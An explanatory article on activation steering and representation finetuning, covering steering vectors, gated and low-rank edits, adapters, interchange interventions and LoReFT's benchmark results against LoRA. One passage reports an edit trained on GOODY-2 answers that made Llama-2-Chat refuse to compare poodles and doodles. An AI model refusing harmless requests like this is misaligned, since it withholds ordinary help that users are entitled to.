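# Learned, input-dependent edits to the hidden states of transformers

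## Hidden states, fixed vectors and edits that depend on the input

Activation steering methods change what a language model writes without changing its weights, the numbers set during training. They edit the model's hidden states, the vectors passed between its layers as it processes text. The simplest methods add the same fixed vector to every hidden state. Others use a function learned from data to compute each edit from the input text. These learned, input-dependent edits grew out of interpretability research, the study of what happens inside neural networks, and are now an alternative to prompting and fine-tuning for controlling a model.

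### What passes between the layers

The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other AI assistants are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of d numbers. A stack of layers then processes these vectors. Each layer produces one vector per token position, called a hidden state or activation and written h. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has 96 layers and d = 12,288, so a ten-token prompt gives 960 hidden states with 12,288 entries each.

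Each layer has an attention part and a feedforward part. Attention moves information between positions: the state at the word "it" can take in information from the state at a noun twenty tokens earlier. The feedforward part treats every position separately. It multiplies h by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others alone, and multiplies by a second matrix. Both parts add their output to h and leave the old contents in place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, writes the state after layer ℓ, leaving out a rescaling step, as

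h_ℓ = h₀ + the sum, over layers 1 to ℓ, of (attention output + feedforward output),

where h₀ is the vector that the token started with. This running sum is the residual stream.

This picture goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which pointed out that whatever one layer adds to the stream stays there until another layer actively removes it. A vector that an experimenter adds at layer 20 therefore reaches all later layers, and through attention it can also affect later tokens. The paper also noted that the stream has no preferred axes, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices to match, and get the same model. So there is little reason to expect any single entry of h to stand for something, and research on steering works with directions, which may lie at any angle to the axes.

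The model computes a probability for every possible next token from the hidden state after the last layer. Training lowers the next-token loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one in a hundred gives 4.6. Many learned edits are trained with the same loss on example texts, updating only the edit's parameters and keeping the model's weights frozen.

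### Adding a fixed vector

An activation edit replaces the hidden state h with h + Δ at a chosen layer, at some or all token positions, and lets the rest of the computation run as usual. If Δ is the same for every input, apart from a strength that the user sets, it is a steering vector.

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, made such vectors from two prompts. They ran the model on "Love" and on "Hate", recorded the hidden states at one layer, and subtracted the "Hate" states from the "Love" states. They then multiplied the difference by a strength and added the result to the hidden states while the model processed other text. With this edit, the model continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love instead of an insult. In GPT-2-XL, whose hidden states have 1,600 entries each, adding a vector for weddings at the best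 layer raised the share of completions that mentioned weddings from about 2% to more than 90%.

The difference in means is a steering vector computed by taking the average hidden state over many texts that show a behaviour and subtracting the average over texts that do not. Averaging over many texts reduces the noise in comparing just two prompts, which differ in many ways besides the behaviour. If the averages are (4,1,0) and (1,1,0), the steering vector is (3,0,0). The last two entries cancel because they are the same in both averages. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) classes this with the methods that need no optimisation, only forward passes and a subtraction.

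The usual explanation for why adding a vector steers a model is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states. On this view, moving h along the direction strengthens the concept, and the projection of h onto it measures how strongly the concept is present. The strong version of the hypothesis covers all concepts and the weak version covers some. *Understanding AI from the Inside* counts the success of steering and of linear classifiers trained on hidden states as evidence for the weak version. It also lists many counterexamples, including features spread over several interacting subspaces, and concludes that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings.

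Even where the hypothesis holds, it does not imply that the same vector should be added at every token. A concept can have a single direction while the right amount to add differs between tokens and is zero for some. Unneeded shifts probably also do some harm. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, varied the strength of several kinds of intervention in Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The models' tendency to give coherent, valid answers was generally highest near zero strength and fell as the strength grew in either direction.

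### From a constant to a computed edit

Making the change depend on the state solves this problem, so that h becomes h + Δ(h). Steering methods then differ mainly in which functions they allow for Δ. The table lists the main forms, from most to least restricted.

| Form | Change Δ(h) | What the hidden state can alter |
|---|---|---|
| Constant vector | αv, with α set by the user | Nothing |
| One direction, computed strength | g(h)v | The distance moved along v, and its sign |
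| Low-rank affine map | B(Ah + b) | Distance and direction, within r dimensions |
| Nonlinear map | f(h), for instance a small neural network | Distance and direction, with thresholds and curves |
| Multi-step map | Several small changes in a row | The same, recomputed after each step |

An affine map multiplies a vector by a matrix and then adds a constant vector. In the third row, the matrix A turns the d entries of h into r numbers, b shifts those numbers, and B turns them back into a vector with d entries. The number r is the rank, provided that neither matrix has redundant rows or columns. The edit depends only on the part of h that lies in the r independent directions given by A, and it can change h only along the r independent directions given by B. When r equals d, these directions span the whole space, so neither limit applies. LoReFT, the main example in *ReFT* (2024), is an edit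 of this type that also overwrites what h held in the chosen directions.

Using a low-rank map limits the number of trainable parameters, which matters because there are often few examples of the wanted behaviour. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) counts 2rd + 1 parameters for such an edit and d + 1 for a steering vector with a strength. In GPT-2-XL, where d = 1,600, a rank-4 edit has about 12,800 parameters and a steering vector about 1,600, while a full-rank affine map would need more than 2.5 million. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes the choice as a statistical trade-off. A plain offset is easy to estimate from little data, but it can't fit a more complicated transformation however much data is available. A richer map can come closer to the right transformation but is harder to estimate in a space with over a thousand dimensions.

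Some methods fall between the rows of the table. *IDEEA* (2026) prepares several steering directions in advance by grouping recorded activations into clusters. At run time it finds the cluster nearest to the last token's activation and uses that cluster's direction. A variant instead picks the direction most closely aligned with the activation. The direction is constant within a cluster and changes abruptly at the border between clusters, so the edit depends on the input without any trained formula.

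### A worked example in three dimensions

Take a model with d = 3. Suppose that moving h along v = (1,0,0) makes the wording more cautious, and that the second entry of h is positive where the text is about medicine and negative elsewhere. To make medical answers more cautious, we can use the second entry of h as the strength, so that Δ(h) = h₂v.

- The medical state (2,3,0) has strength 3 and becomes (5,3,0).
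- The other state, (2,−1,0), has strength −1 and becomes (1,−1,0).

In matrix form, this edit multiplies h by a 3 × 3 matrix with a 1 in the first row and second column and zeros everywhere else. The matrix has rank one because it reads only from the second axis and writes only to the first. A fixed vector of strength 3 would have moved both states equally, to (5,3,0) and (5,−1,0), making the model three units more cautious whatever the input.

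The computed strength targets the edit better, but it has unintentionally made the non-medical text less cautious than it was. A gate fixes this. It is a number computed from the hidden state that sets how strongly the edit acts on a given token. If the gate is ReLU(h₂), the first state still becomes (5,3,0). For the second, ReLU turns −1 into 0, so (2,−1,0) doesn't change.

An affine map can match the gate on these two states, since a strength of ¾h₂ + ¾ gives 3 for the first and 0 for the second. It fails on a third state that is further from medicine, (2,−5,0), where the strength is −3 and the edit moves the state to (−1,−5,0). The gate leaves this state unchanged because it is zero for all negative h₂, whereas an affine strength that rises with h₂ is zero at only one value. An edit that applies only when h₂ is positive is therefore nonlinear, even if it always moves the state along the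 same line.

Multi-step edits, or flows, add something only when one step changes a value that the next step depends on. In the example above, the edit depends on the second entry and changes only the first, so two half-steps give the same result as one full step. If the strength is the *first* entry instead, one full step takes that entry from 2 to 4, while two half-steps take it from 2 to 3 and then to 4.5. Both results are still fixed multiples of the starting value. A chain of affine steps is always equivalent to one affine map, so the steps must be nonlinear to produce a new kind of map.

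### Two meanings of "input-dependent"

In the example, the edit depends on h, the state of the token that the model is processing. That state already reflects the earlier text, because attention adds information from previous positions at every layer. An edit computed from h alone can therefore respond to the whole conversation, to the extent that h summarises it.

An edit can also depend on a written description of the behaviour wanted, such as "mention the sea" or "answer formally". A hypernetwork, a network whose output is an edit for another network, produces the edit from the description, so a new behaviour needs no new training run. In principle, either kind of dependence can occur without the other. A network could turn a description into a vector and add it unchanged to every token, while the gate above responds to each token but works for only one behaviour.

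*Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve methods on two separate properties. Ten are "adaptive", meaning that the edit depends on the current hidden state h. Only two of these ten, the hypernetwork HyperSteer and the paper's own flow-based method FLAS, are also "zero-shot", meaning that they need no retraining for each concept. None of the other methods is zero-shot.

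The terms for input-dependent edits are not settled. In *Does Steering Break Your Model*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) mark only eight of the 33 entries in a catalogue of steering methods as having "adaptive strength". They leave out LoReFT, although the hidden state h appears in its formula, because the label refers to a gate or a self-adjusting strength, and LoReFT has neither as a separate part. The formula is therefore a safer guide than this label to whether an edit depends on the input.

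### What the edits compete with

Anyone who wants a model to behave differently has three established options, and a steering method has to justify itself against them.

Prompting puts an instruction or some examples before the user's text. It needs no training or access to the model's internals. Yang and colleagues use a prompting baseline in which a language model writes a short steering text for each concept. Prompting has no parameter for adjusting the strength of its effect. Ostermann and colleagues also note that results can vary with the prompt's phrasing and the order of its examples.

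Full fine-tuning continues training the model on examples of the wanted behaviour and updates every weight. It is the most flexible option, but it takes the most storage because each task produces a new set of weights as large as the original. It can also damage abilities the model already had.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps most of the benefit at a fraction of the size. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) froze each original weight matrix W₀ and trained an addition BA, the product of two thin matrices with rank r. For an input x, the layer then computes W₀x + BAx. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unmodified model. In GPT-3, with r = 4 and additions to two kinds of attention matrix, the file stored for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Adding BA into W₀ after training lets the model run as fast as before.

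LoRA is a strong alternative to editing hidden states. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets when applied to all layers with a well-chosen learning rate. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own answers, even rank 1 was enough to match full fine-tuning. LoRA fell behind full fine-tuning when the dataset exceeded the capacity of the added matrices.

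LoRA is also closely related to the activation edits it competes with. Xu and colleagues write each method as a change to the output of one of the model's linear layers. A steering vector adds a constant, which is the same as changing the layer's bias, the constant that many such layers already add. LoRA adds BA times the layer's input, a low-rank change that depends on the input, much like the third row of the table. In practice, LoRA alters matrices inside the attention and feedforward parts and normally acts on every token, while an activation edit can act directly on the residual stream at one layer and skip the tokens that do not need it. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) derives an equivalence between the two kinds of change, but only to first order, so it may fail when the changes are large.

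## Early edits and causal experiments on subspaces, 2019–2023

The low-rank edits of 2024 grew out of two lines of work. In one, engineers wanted to adapt a frozen model to new tasks and topics. In the other, interpretability researchers swapped parts of hidden states between inputs to find out what those parts do.

### Adapters

Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, wanted to serve many tasks from one copy of BERT, a Google transformer often used to classify text. They froze its main weights and put small trainable networks, called adapters, inside every layer. An adapter takes a vector x with d entries and returns

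x + U·σ(Dx + p) + q.

The matrix D projects x down to m numbers, σ is a nonlinear function, and U projects the result back up to d entries. The constants p and q are also learned. Everything after the first x is the edit, which would be a low-rank affine map with one extra constant if σ were removed. Because of σ, an adapter can respond to a direction only when x's component along it passes a threshold, like the ReLU gate in the medical example. This 2019 design was therefore already a nonlinear low-rank edit.

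Each BERT layer got two adapters, one on the attention output and one on the feedforward output. Each adapter acts on every token, just before the layer adds the output to the residual stream. D and U start near zero, so training begins from an almost unchanged model. Training could fail if the starting values changed the model too much.

An adapter has 2md + d + m parameters. In BERT-large, where d = 1,024, an adapter with m = 64 has about 132,000 parameters. The 48 adapters together have about 6.3 million, or 2% of the model's 330 million. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, adapters of this size averaged 79.6 and full fine-tuning averaged 80.4. Choosing the best m for each task raised the adapters' average to 80.0.

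*Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021) later described adapters, LoRA and prefix tuning (which trains extra key and value vectors for attention) as methods that each learn a change Δh to a hidden vector. They differ in which vector they change and how they combine Δh with it.

### Optimising an edit for each token or sentence

Adapters need labelled examples and a training run for every task. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, instead computed edits while the model was writing. Their method, PPLM, pairs GPT-2 with a scorer that measures how well the text fits a topic or sentiment. The scorer can be a one-layer classifier or just a list of words, in which case the score is the log of the total probability that GPT-2 gives to the listed words. For each new token, PPLM goes through four steps:

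1. It runs the model and computes the score.
2. It works backwards through the network to find the gradient, the direction in which changing the stored states would raise the score fastest.
3. It moves the states a short way in that direction. It takes 3 to 10 such steps, recomputing the gradient each time.
4. It runs the model from the changed states and samples the next token.

PPLM edits keys and values, which are vectors that attention computes from the hidden states of earlier tokens and keeps in memory. The edits therefore change the model's stored representation of the text so far. A penalty on the distance between the new and original next-token probabilities keeps the output from becoming nonsense that scores well.

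Human judges found 11.1% of GPT-2's ordinary samples to be on topic, compared with 46.9% of the samples written with PPLM's edits. Generating several edited samples and keeping the one with the best score raised this to 51.7%. The same selection without edits reached only 15.8%, so most of the gain came from changing the states. In the sentiment test, by contrast, selection alone (41.5%) did about as well as edits alone (39.6%), and both together reached 73.7%. The edits alone also lowered the fluency rating there from 3.54 to 2.79 out of 5.

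PPLM adapts its edit closely to the text, but this takes several backward passes per token. It also does not learn a function from h to Δ that it could reuse on other texts.

In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) optimised one vector per sentence. They added a random vector of at most 768 numbers to the hidden states of a small GPT-2 and adjusted it by gradient descent to make the frozen model write a chosen sentence. Adding the vector in layer 6 or 7 of 12 reproduced the sentences almost perfectly, scoring above 99 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 100. Adding it to the initial token vectors scored 34, and adding it just before the output scored 7.

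This degree of control has little practical use if the user must already know the sentence. For a more general edit, Subramani and colleagues subtracted the average vector for 100 negative review sentences from the average for 100 positive ones, and added the difference to the vector of a new sentence. With the difference scaled by 2, "the desserts were very bland" became "the desserts were very tasty". This is a difference in means, though it averages optimised vectors instead of recorded hidden states.

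### REMEDI: from a description to an edit

Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023), in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, moved the optimisation into a single training run. Their method, REMEDI, learns a map from a written description to an edit. To make a model treat Anita as a lawyer, REMEDI runs the words "is a lawyer" through the model and averages their hidden states into a vector a. It then replaces the hidden state h at Anita's name with

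h + Wa + c.

The matrix W and the constant c are learned from 5,000 examples. Training raises the probability of a continuation that fits the description. For example, if John plays the oboe, he probably went to work at the concert hall. For facts that the model has already learned, training also lowers the probability of the old answer. A last term in the loss penalises changes to the model's predictions between the name and the answer.

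REMEDI's edit, Wa + c, depends on the description but not on the hidden state h being edited, so the same description gives every name the same shift.

Hernandez and colleagues tested learned edits to hidden states on GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. Given one sentence from a person's biography and 28 possible occupations, GPT-J ranked the correct occupation first 55% of the time. With an edit computed from the same sentence, it did so 71% of the time. In a second test, the edits had to overwrite facts, such as which sport an athlete played. GPT-J assigned the new fact a higher probability than the old one in 98.2% of cases, compared with 80.2% when the prompt simply stated the new fact. But the edits also changed more of what GPT-J wrote about the subject. After an edit that changed the mathematician Leonhard Euler's field to opera, GPT-J wrote that he was born in Venice.

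Hernandez and colleagues could have fit W more easily by training a classifier to detect an attribute in the hidden state. They decided against it because a hidden state can contain information that doesn't affect the model's output.

### Why fixed vectors took over in 2023

REMEDI needs thousands of examples, and its matrix W has nearly 17 million entries in GPT-J. Activation Addition, which produced the "Love" minus "Hate" vector, needs only two prompts and no training, so a researcher can try a new behaviour almost at once. Turner and colleagues also used it to reduce toxic text from OPT, a Meta model. The average toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112, but the text became somewhat less fluent.

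In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) used a fixed edit to make models more truthful. They started from the observation that a classifier reading the internal states of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model could tell true answers from false ones far more often than the model gave true answers. Each attention layer has many heads that work in parallel, and the researchers trained a linear classifier on each head's output. They picked the heads with the most accurate classifiers, 48 in the main setting, and shifted each one's output in the direction from its average for false answers to its average for true ones.

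Each shift is the same for every token, so the shifts within a layer add up to one constant vector. Storing that vector in the model's biases lets the model run at its normal speed. As few as 40 examples were enough to find the heads and directions.

TruthfulQA is a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. On a score that multiplies truthfulness by informativeness, the edit raised Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%. When each method could use only 5% of the questions, the edit raised plain LLaMA from 30.5% to 43.5%, while putting example answers in the prompt raised it further, to 49.5%. Combining the two raised it to 51.4%.

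Fixed vectors were also useful for testing the linear representation hypothesis. A trained map with millions of parameters might produce a behaviour through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use, but a vector made by subtracting averages isn't trained on the output. If such a vector produces the behaviour, its direction probably already played a part in the model's computation. Li and colleagues found that random directions had almost no effect (31.2%), while the difference in means reached 42.3% on the same test. They also found that a second classifier, restricted to directions perpendicular to the first classifier's direction, still did better than chance, which suggests that truthfulness occupies a subspace rather than a single direction.

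### Swapping part of a hidden state

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) used interchange interventions to test whether a network uses the information in a hidden state. These interventions copy part of the network's state from one run into another.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we think it first stores the sum of the first two at some location L. We run it on a source input, (4,5,6), and record the state at L, which should represent 9. Then we run it on a base input, (1,2,3), but replace the state at L with the recorded one. If the hypothesis is right, the network outputs 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6.

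L is hard to find. Early experiments looked for groups of neurons (single entries of the hidden state), but a variable may lie along a direction that mixes many entries. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) showed the problem in a network with two hidden neurons. The network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs "true" if its hidden entries add up to more than 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1.

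- The base input (0,1) gives the hidden state (−0.34, 0.94), with sum 0.60, so the output is "false".
- The source input (1,1) gives (0.60, 1.28), with sum 1.88, so the output is "true".

Copying the first input's value from source to base should make the output "true", since both inputs would then count as 1. Copying the first *neuron* gives the values (0.60, 0.94), which sum to 1.54, and the output stays "false". The network stores the first input along the direction (0.94, 0.34), which uses both neurons.

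A distributed interchange intervention makes the swap along such directions. In the compact notation of *ReFT*, it replaces the base state b with

b + Rᵀ(Rs − Rb),

where s is the source state at the same place. (Here b is a hidden state, not the constant of an affine map.) R is a matrix with r rows, each of length one and perpendicular to the others. Rb and Rs read off the two states' coordinates along those rows, and Rᵀ turns the difference back into a vector with d entries. Everything in b that is perpendicular to the rows stays as it was. In the example, R is the single row (0.94, 0.34), Rb is 0 and Rs is 1. The edit adds (0.94, 0.34) to the base state and gives (0.60, 1.28), so the output becomes "true".

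For a given source, this is a low-rank affine map of the base state. Unlike a steering vector, it replaces the base's value with the source's, so a base that already has that value doesn't change, and any other base changes by the difference between the two values.

### How distributed alignment search finds R

Geiger and colleagues learned R with a method they called distributed alignment search. It requires a hypothesis written as a small program that solves the same task as the network and has a named intermediate variable.

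1. Draw a base input and a source input.
2. Run the program on the base, but give the variable the value it has for the source. The result is the target answer.
3. Run the network on both inputs, apply the swap with the current R, and let the base run continue to its output.
4. Measure the loss between the network's output and the target answer, and adjust R by gradient descent. The network and the program stay frozen.

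The researcher chooses r in advance. R normally comes from a rotation of the space, but *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method with any learnable, invertible function in place of the rotation.

The measure of success is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the program's answer. Geiger and colleagues took 100% to mean that the program is a faithful simplification of the network, with the subspace holding the variable and later layers using it as the program does. Other researchers have since disputed how much such swaps prove. The 2023 paper itself reports a cautionary result from a BERT model. One subspace passed the swap test perfectly as a record of whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal", but a second search inside that subspace split it almost perfectly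 into separate records of the two words.

### A price test in Alpaca

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied the method to the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca, but changed it so that training also set the size of each subspace. The prompt told the model to say yes only if an item cost between two given amounts, and then named a price. Alpaca answered 85% of these prompts correctly.

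They tested four programs that all solve the task. The first has a single yes/no variable for whether the price is above the lower limit. The second adds a variable for the upper limit. The third computes the midpoint of the range and the price's distance from it. The fourth passes the whole range along as one variable.

For example, a base prompt might give a range of $3 to $8 and a price of $2, so the right answer is no. In the source prompt, the price is above the lower limit. After the swap, the first program treats $2 as above the lower limit, and since $2 is also below $8, its answer becomes yes. The experiment tests whether Alpaca's answer changes too.

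| Program | Best interchange intervention accuracy |
|---|---|
| Lower limit only | 0.90 |
| Lower and upper limit | 0.86 |
| Midpoint | 0.70 |
| Whole range as one variable | 0.72 |

The two programs that check limits matched or beat Alpaca's accuracy on the task, while the other two scored well below it. Where the search succeeded, each variable needed only 5–10% of the hidden-state space. At one well-aligned position, replacing the learned R with a random one cut the two-limit program's accuracy from 0.83 to 0.53. The R learned for one price range also worked on another (0.94 and 0.95), and an R learned on yes/no answers still reached 0.83 when the prompt asked for "True" or "False".

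These transfer tests matter because the search can also fit noise. In a LLaMA model with random weights, which could not do the task, Wu and colleagues still found subspaces with accuracies of up to 0.69, about the same as always giving the most common answer. On the transfer tests, accuracy fell to zero.

### From a test to a control method

A swap can change a model's answer, but it requires a source input whose hidden state already has the right contents, which someone trying to improve answers to new prompts doesn't have. LoReFT, the main method in *ReFT*, keeps R but replaces the source's coordinates Rs with a learned affine function of h, the hidden state being edited, so it doesn't require a second run of the model.

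LoReFT also has a different training target. It trains R and the new function together to make the model produce the right outputs on task examples, whereas distributed alignment search trains R to reproduce the answers of a hypothesised program. LoReFT's training can choose any directions, and any values to write into them, that lower the loss, so it does not test a hypothesis about the subspace.

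## Low-rank edits trained as an alternative to weight fine-tuning, 2024

### From a swap to an overwrite

The swap in a distributed interchange intervention, b + Rᵀ(Rs − Rb), needs the source state s only for Rs, a list of r numbers. LoReFT instead computes r numbers from the state it is editing:

h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh).

From here on, b stands for a learned constant with r entries. W is a learned matrix of the same shape as R, with r rows and d columns. The edit takes four steps:

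1. Rh reads the coordinates that h currently has along the rows of R.
2. Wh + b computes the coordinates that h should have. Nothing constrains W, so it can read from any direction, including directions that the edit never changes.
3. The subtraction gives the distance from the current coordinates to the wanted ones.
4. Rᵀ turns these r distances into a vector with d entries, which the edit adds to h.

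In a rank-1 example with d = 3, R = (1,0,0), W = (0,2,0) and b = 1, LoReFT sets the first entry of the hidden state to twice the second plus one, whatever the first entry was before. For the state (2,3,5), the new first entry is 2 × 3 + 1 = 7, so the edit adds 5 to the first entry and gives (7,3,5). For (9,3,5), the edit subtracts 2 and gives the same result. A steering vector would have kept these two states seven units apart, because it adds the same vector to both.

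The overwriting is exact because R has orthonormal rows, meaning that each row has length one and is perpendicular to the others. Suppose R were (2,0,0) instead. The reading of (2,3,5) would be 4 and the target still 7, so the edit would add 3 × (2,0,0) and give (8,3,5), which has a reading of 16 instead of 7. If the rows were not perpendicular, writing along one row would also change the coordinate along another. The coordinates after the edit are Rh + RRᵀ(Wh + b − Rh), which equals Wh + b when RRᵀ is the identity matrix, and this is the definition of orthonormal rows.

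Perpendicular rows also keep separately trained parts of an edit from overwriting each other. In *ReFT*, researchers split a rank-8 edit into two groups of four rows. They trained one group to complete text in German and the other to follow English instructions. With both groups active, LLaMA-7B answered English questions in German. The paper shows this for two sample questions and gives no success rate.

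### What DiReFT drops

DiReFT is a simpler variant that takes less time to train:

h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b).

DiReFT adds W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b) to the hidden state h. Unlike LoReFT, it doesn't subtract the hidden state's current coordinates in the edited subspace, and both of its matrices can take any values. With W₁ = (0,2,0), W₂ = (1,0,0) and b = 1, it changes h = (2,3,5) to (9,3,5), because it adds 7 to the first entry instead of setting that entry to 7.

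DiReFT can still learn to overwrite. With W₁ = (−1,2,0), the amount added is −2 + 6 + 1 = 5, and the result is (7,3,5), as with LoReFT. Setting W₂ = R and W₁ = W − R turns any LoReFT edit into a DiReFT edit. Any DiReFT edit can also be written as a LoReFT edit by choosing an R with orthonormal rows whose span includes the rows of W₂, then adjusting W and b to match. The two formulas therefore describe the same set of edits, the affine maps of rank r or less. Any difference in their results must come from training, which starts from different values and follows a different path through the set.

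This set includes some older methods. If W = R, the edit adds the constant Rᵀb, which is a steering vector. If W and b are both zero, the edit removes the component of h in the row space of R.

### Training, and the choice of tokens and layers

LoReFT learns R, W and b from pairs of prompts and correct answers, using the next-token loss on the answer. The model predicts each answer token from the prompt and the correct answer tokens before it. For classification tasks, LoReFT also trains a small classifier on the first token's final hidden state.

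Each edit changes the hidden states of only the first p and last s tokens of the prompt, not those of generated tokens. Later layers compute keys and values from the edited states, and the model stores these and uses them to generate the answer, so each edit runs only once per prompt.

The user has to choose p, s, the rank and the layers, and whether to tie the maps, which means using the same ones for the first and last tokens in a layer. *ReFT* recommends tying where possible, because it halves the parameter count and can improve results. It also suggests starting with all layers and a low rank, such as 4. Editing several tokens always worked better than editing one, but editing too many could slow training.

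For the LLaMA-7B reasoning tasks, the published training script uses rank 8 in all 32 layers, on seven tokens at each end of the prompt, with one shared map per layer. The hidden states have 4,096 entries, so the count is:

- R and W have 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 entries each, and b has 8, which makes 65,544 per layer.
- Over 32 layers, this comes to 2,097,408 parameters, or 0.031% of the model's 6.7 billion.

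The same total appears in a log posted on GitHub (dyahadila (2024), in *[P0] Can't reproduce commonsense reasoning numbers*). That run failed for reasons the thread did not settle, so the log confirms the size of the edit but not its accuracy. DiReFT's best settings reached the same total with rank 16 in eight layers and separate maps for the two ends of the prompt. LoRA, at the size used for comparison, trained about 27 times as many parameters.

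Smaller edits can also change a model's behavior noticeably. The researchers trained a rank-4 edit, with 32,772 parameters, at one layer and one token of Llama-2-Chat. Training used five sample answers from GOODY-2, a chatbot that refuses almost every request, and took less than 30 seconds. The edited model then declined to say whether poodles or doodles are cuter.

### Results on four kinds of task

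The researchers compared LoReFT with LoRA and other methods on commonsense questions, arithmetic, instruction following and GLUE. These are the main results from *ReFT*:

| Task and model | LoReFT | DiReFT | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense, LLaMA-7B | 80.2 | 79.0 | 74.7 |
| Commonsense, LLaMA-13B | 83.3 | 82.2 | 80.5 |
| Commonsense, Llama-3 8B | 86.6 | 85.4 | 80.8 |
| Arithmetic, LLaMA-7B | 42.6 | 40.6 | 46.9 |
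| Arithmetic, LLaMA-13B | 49.6 | 48.0 | 51.1 |
| Instruction following, Llama-2 7B | 85.6 | 84.9 | 81.5 |
| GLUE, RoBERTa-base | 84.2 | 83.2 | 84.7 |
| GLUE, RoBERTa-large | 88.2 | 87.4 | 88.1 |

The commonsense score is the average accuracy on eight multiple-choice datasets, where the model answers without any reasoning. LoReFT also beat DoRA, a refinement of LoRA that scored 78.1 on LLaMA-7B. About half of that lead came from HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the right ending for a text. LoReFT scored 93.1 on it and DoRA 84.8.

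To test instruction following, the researchers trained models on UltraFeedback, a set of highly rated answers to instructions. GPT-4 then compared the models' answers with those of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. The model trained with LoReFT won 85.6% of the comparisons, and the fully fine-tuned model won 80.9%. A LoReFT model trained on only 1,000 examples, which took 18 minutes on one GPU, won 81.9%.

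On GLUE, LoReFT roughly matched LoRA while training about one-sixteenth as many parameters. Full fine-tuning was slightly better than both, scoring 85.6 with the smaller RoBERTa and 88.6 with the larger one.

### The weakness in arithmetic

On the arithmetic tasks, models had to write out their reasoning before answering. LoReFT trailed LoRA most on GSM8K, a set of multi-step grade-school word problems, where LLaMA-7B scored 26.0 with LoReFT and 37.5 with LoRA. The researchers suggested that this was because longer answers reduce the influence of edits made only to the prompt, and because arithmetic is harder than the commonsense tasks.

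Length can't be the whole explanation, because LoReFT did well at instruction following, where answers are also long. A memorisation test gave further evidence that editing one token can influence a long text. The researchers trained a simplified rank-1 edit, with 4,097 parameters, on the last token of a fixed prompt. In most layers, this edit made LLaMA-7B reproduce the first 2,048 tokens of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* without error. When the target text was a random sequence, the model could recover only up to 128 tokens. The model had therefore probably memorised most of the *Alice* passage already, and the edit only had to trigger its recall.

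*What is representation finetuning?* (2024), a web page by the same researchers, offers a similar explanation for the instruction-following result. On this account, the model gained the necessary abilities in pretraining and fine-tuning mostly changes its style, so putting the first few tokens into the right state may be enough. If this is correct, prompt edits should work best when the model can already do the task and needs only a cue. LLaMA-7B did multi-step arithmetic badly. The gap was smaller on LLaMA-13B, at 1.5 points instead of 4.3, which fits the explanation, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

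### Is this an adapter under another name?

Houlsby and colleagues' adapter is also a low-rank affine edit if its nonlinear function is removed, and *ReFT* describes DiReFT as LoRA applied directly to hidden states. These edits could therefore seem to be adapters and LoRA under a new name rather than an alternative to them.

According to "ReFT: Representation Finetuning for Language Models", older methods don't account for a token's position in the sequence. An adapter or a LoRA matrix acts on every token, while ReFT includes choosing which tokens to edit. A later version could edit the first token in early layers and the last token in later ones.

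The reply identifies a real difference in how the methods are used, but it does not defend the formula as new. Other methods can also be applied to selected tokens. *PreFT* (Lanpouthakoun, Arora and colleagues, 2026) defined both LoRA and ReFT as adapters with an adjustable set of positions, and ran LoRA on prompt tokens alone. Four of the seven researchers had also worked on ReFT.

LoReFT has to run as an extra step, a practical disadvantage compared with LoRA, because the residual stream has no weights to absorb the edit. However, a rank-8 edit to the last prompt token in ten layers added only about 0.05 seconds to the time LLaMA-7B took to generate 256 tokens.

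### Did the baselines get a fair chance?

The LoRA scores on these tasks came from earlier papers, and LoReFT had trained for longer, with six passes through the commonsense data and twelve through the arithmetic data, compared with three for LoRA and DoRA. In a rerun with three passes and the same number of training steps, LoReFT's commonsense score on LLaMA-7B fell only from 80.2 to 79.5, still above LoRA and DoRA. Its arithmetic score fell from 42.6 to 39.3, which widened LoRA's lead to 7.6 points.

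"ReFT: Representation Finetuning for Language Models" also argues that some earlier papers had an unfair advantage, because many researchers in this field choose settings by looking at test scores. LoReFT's settings were chosen on 300 held-out GSM8K training problems and reused for the commonsense tasks without further tuning.

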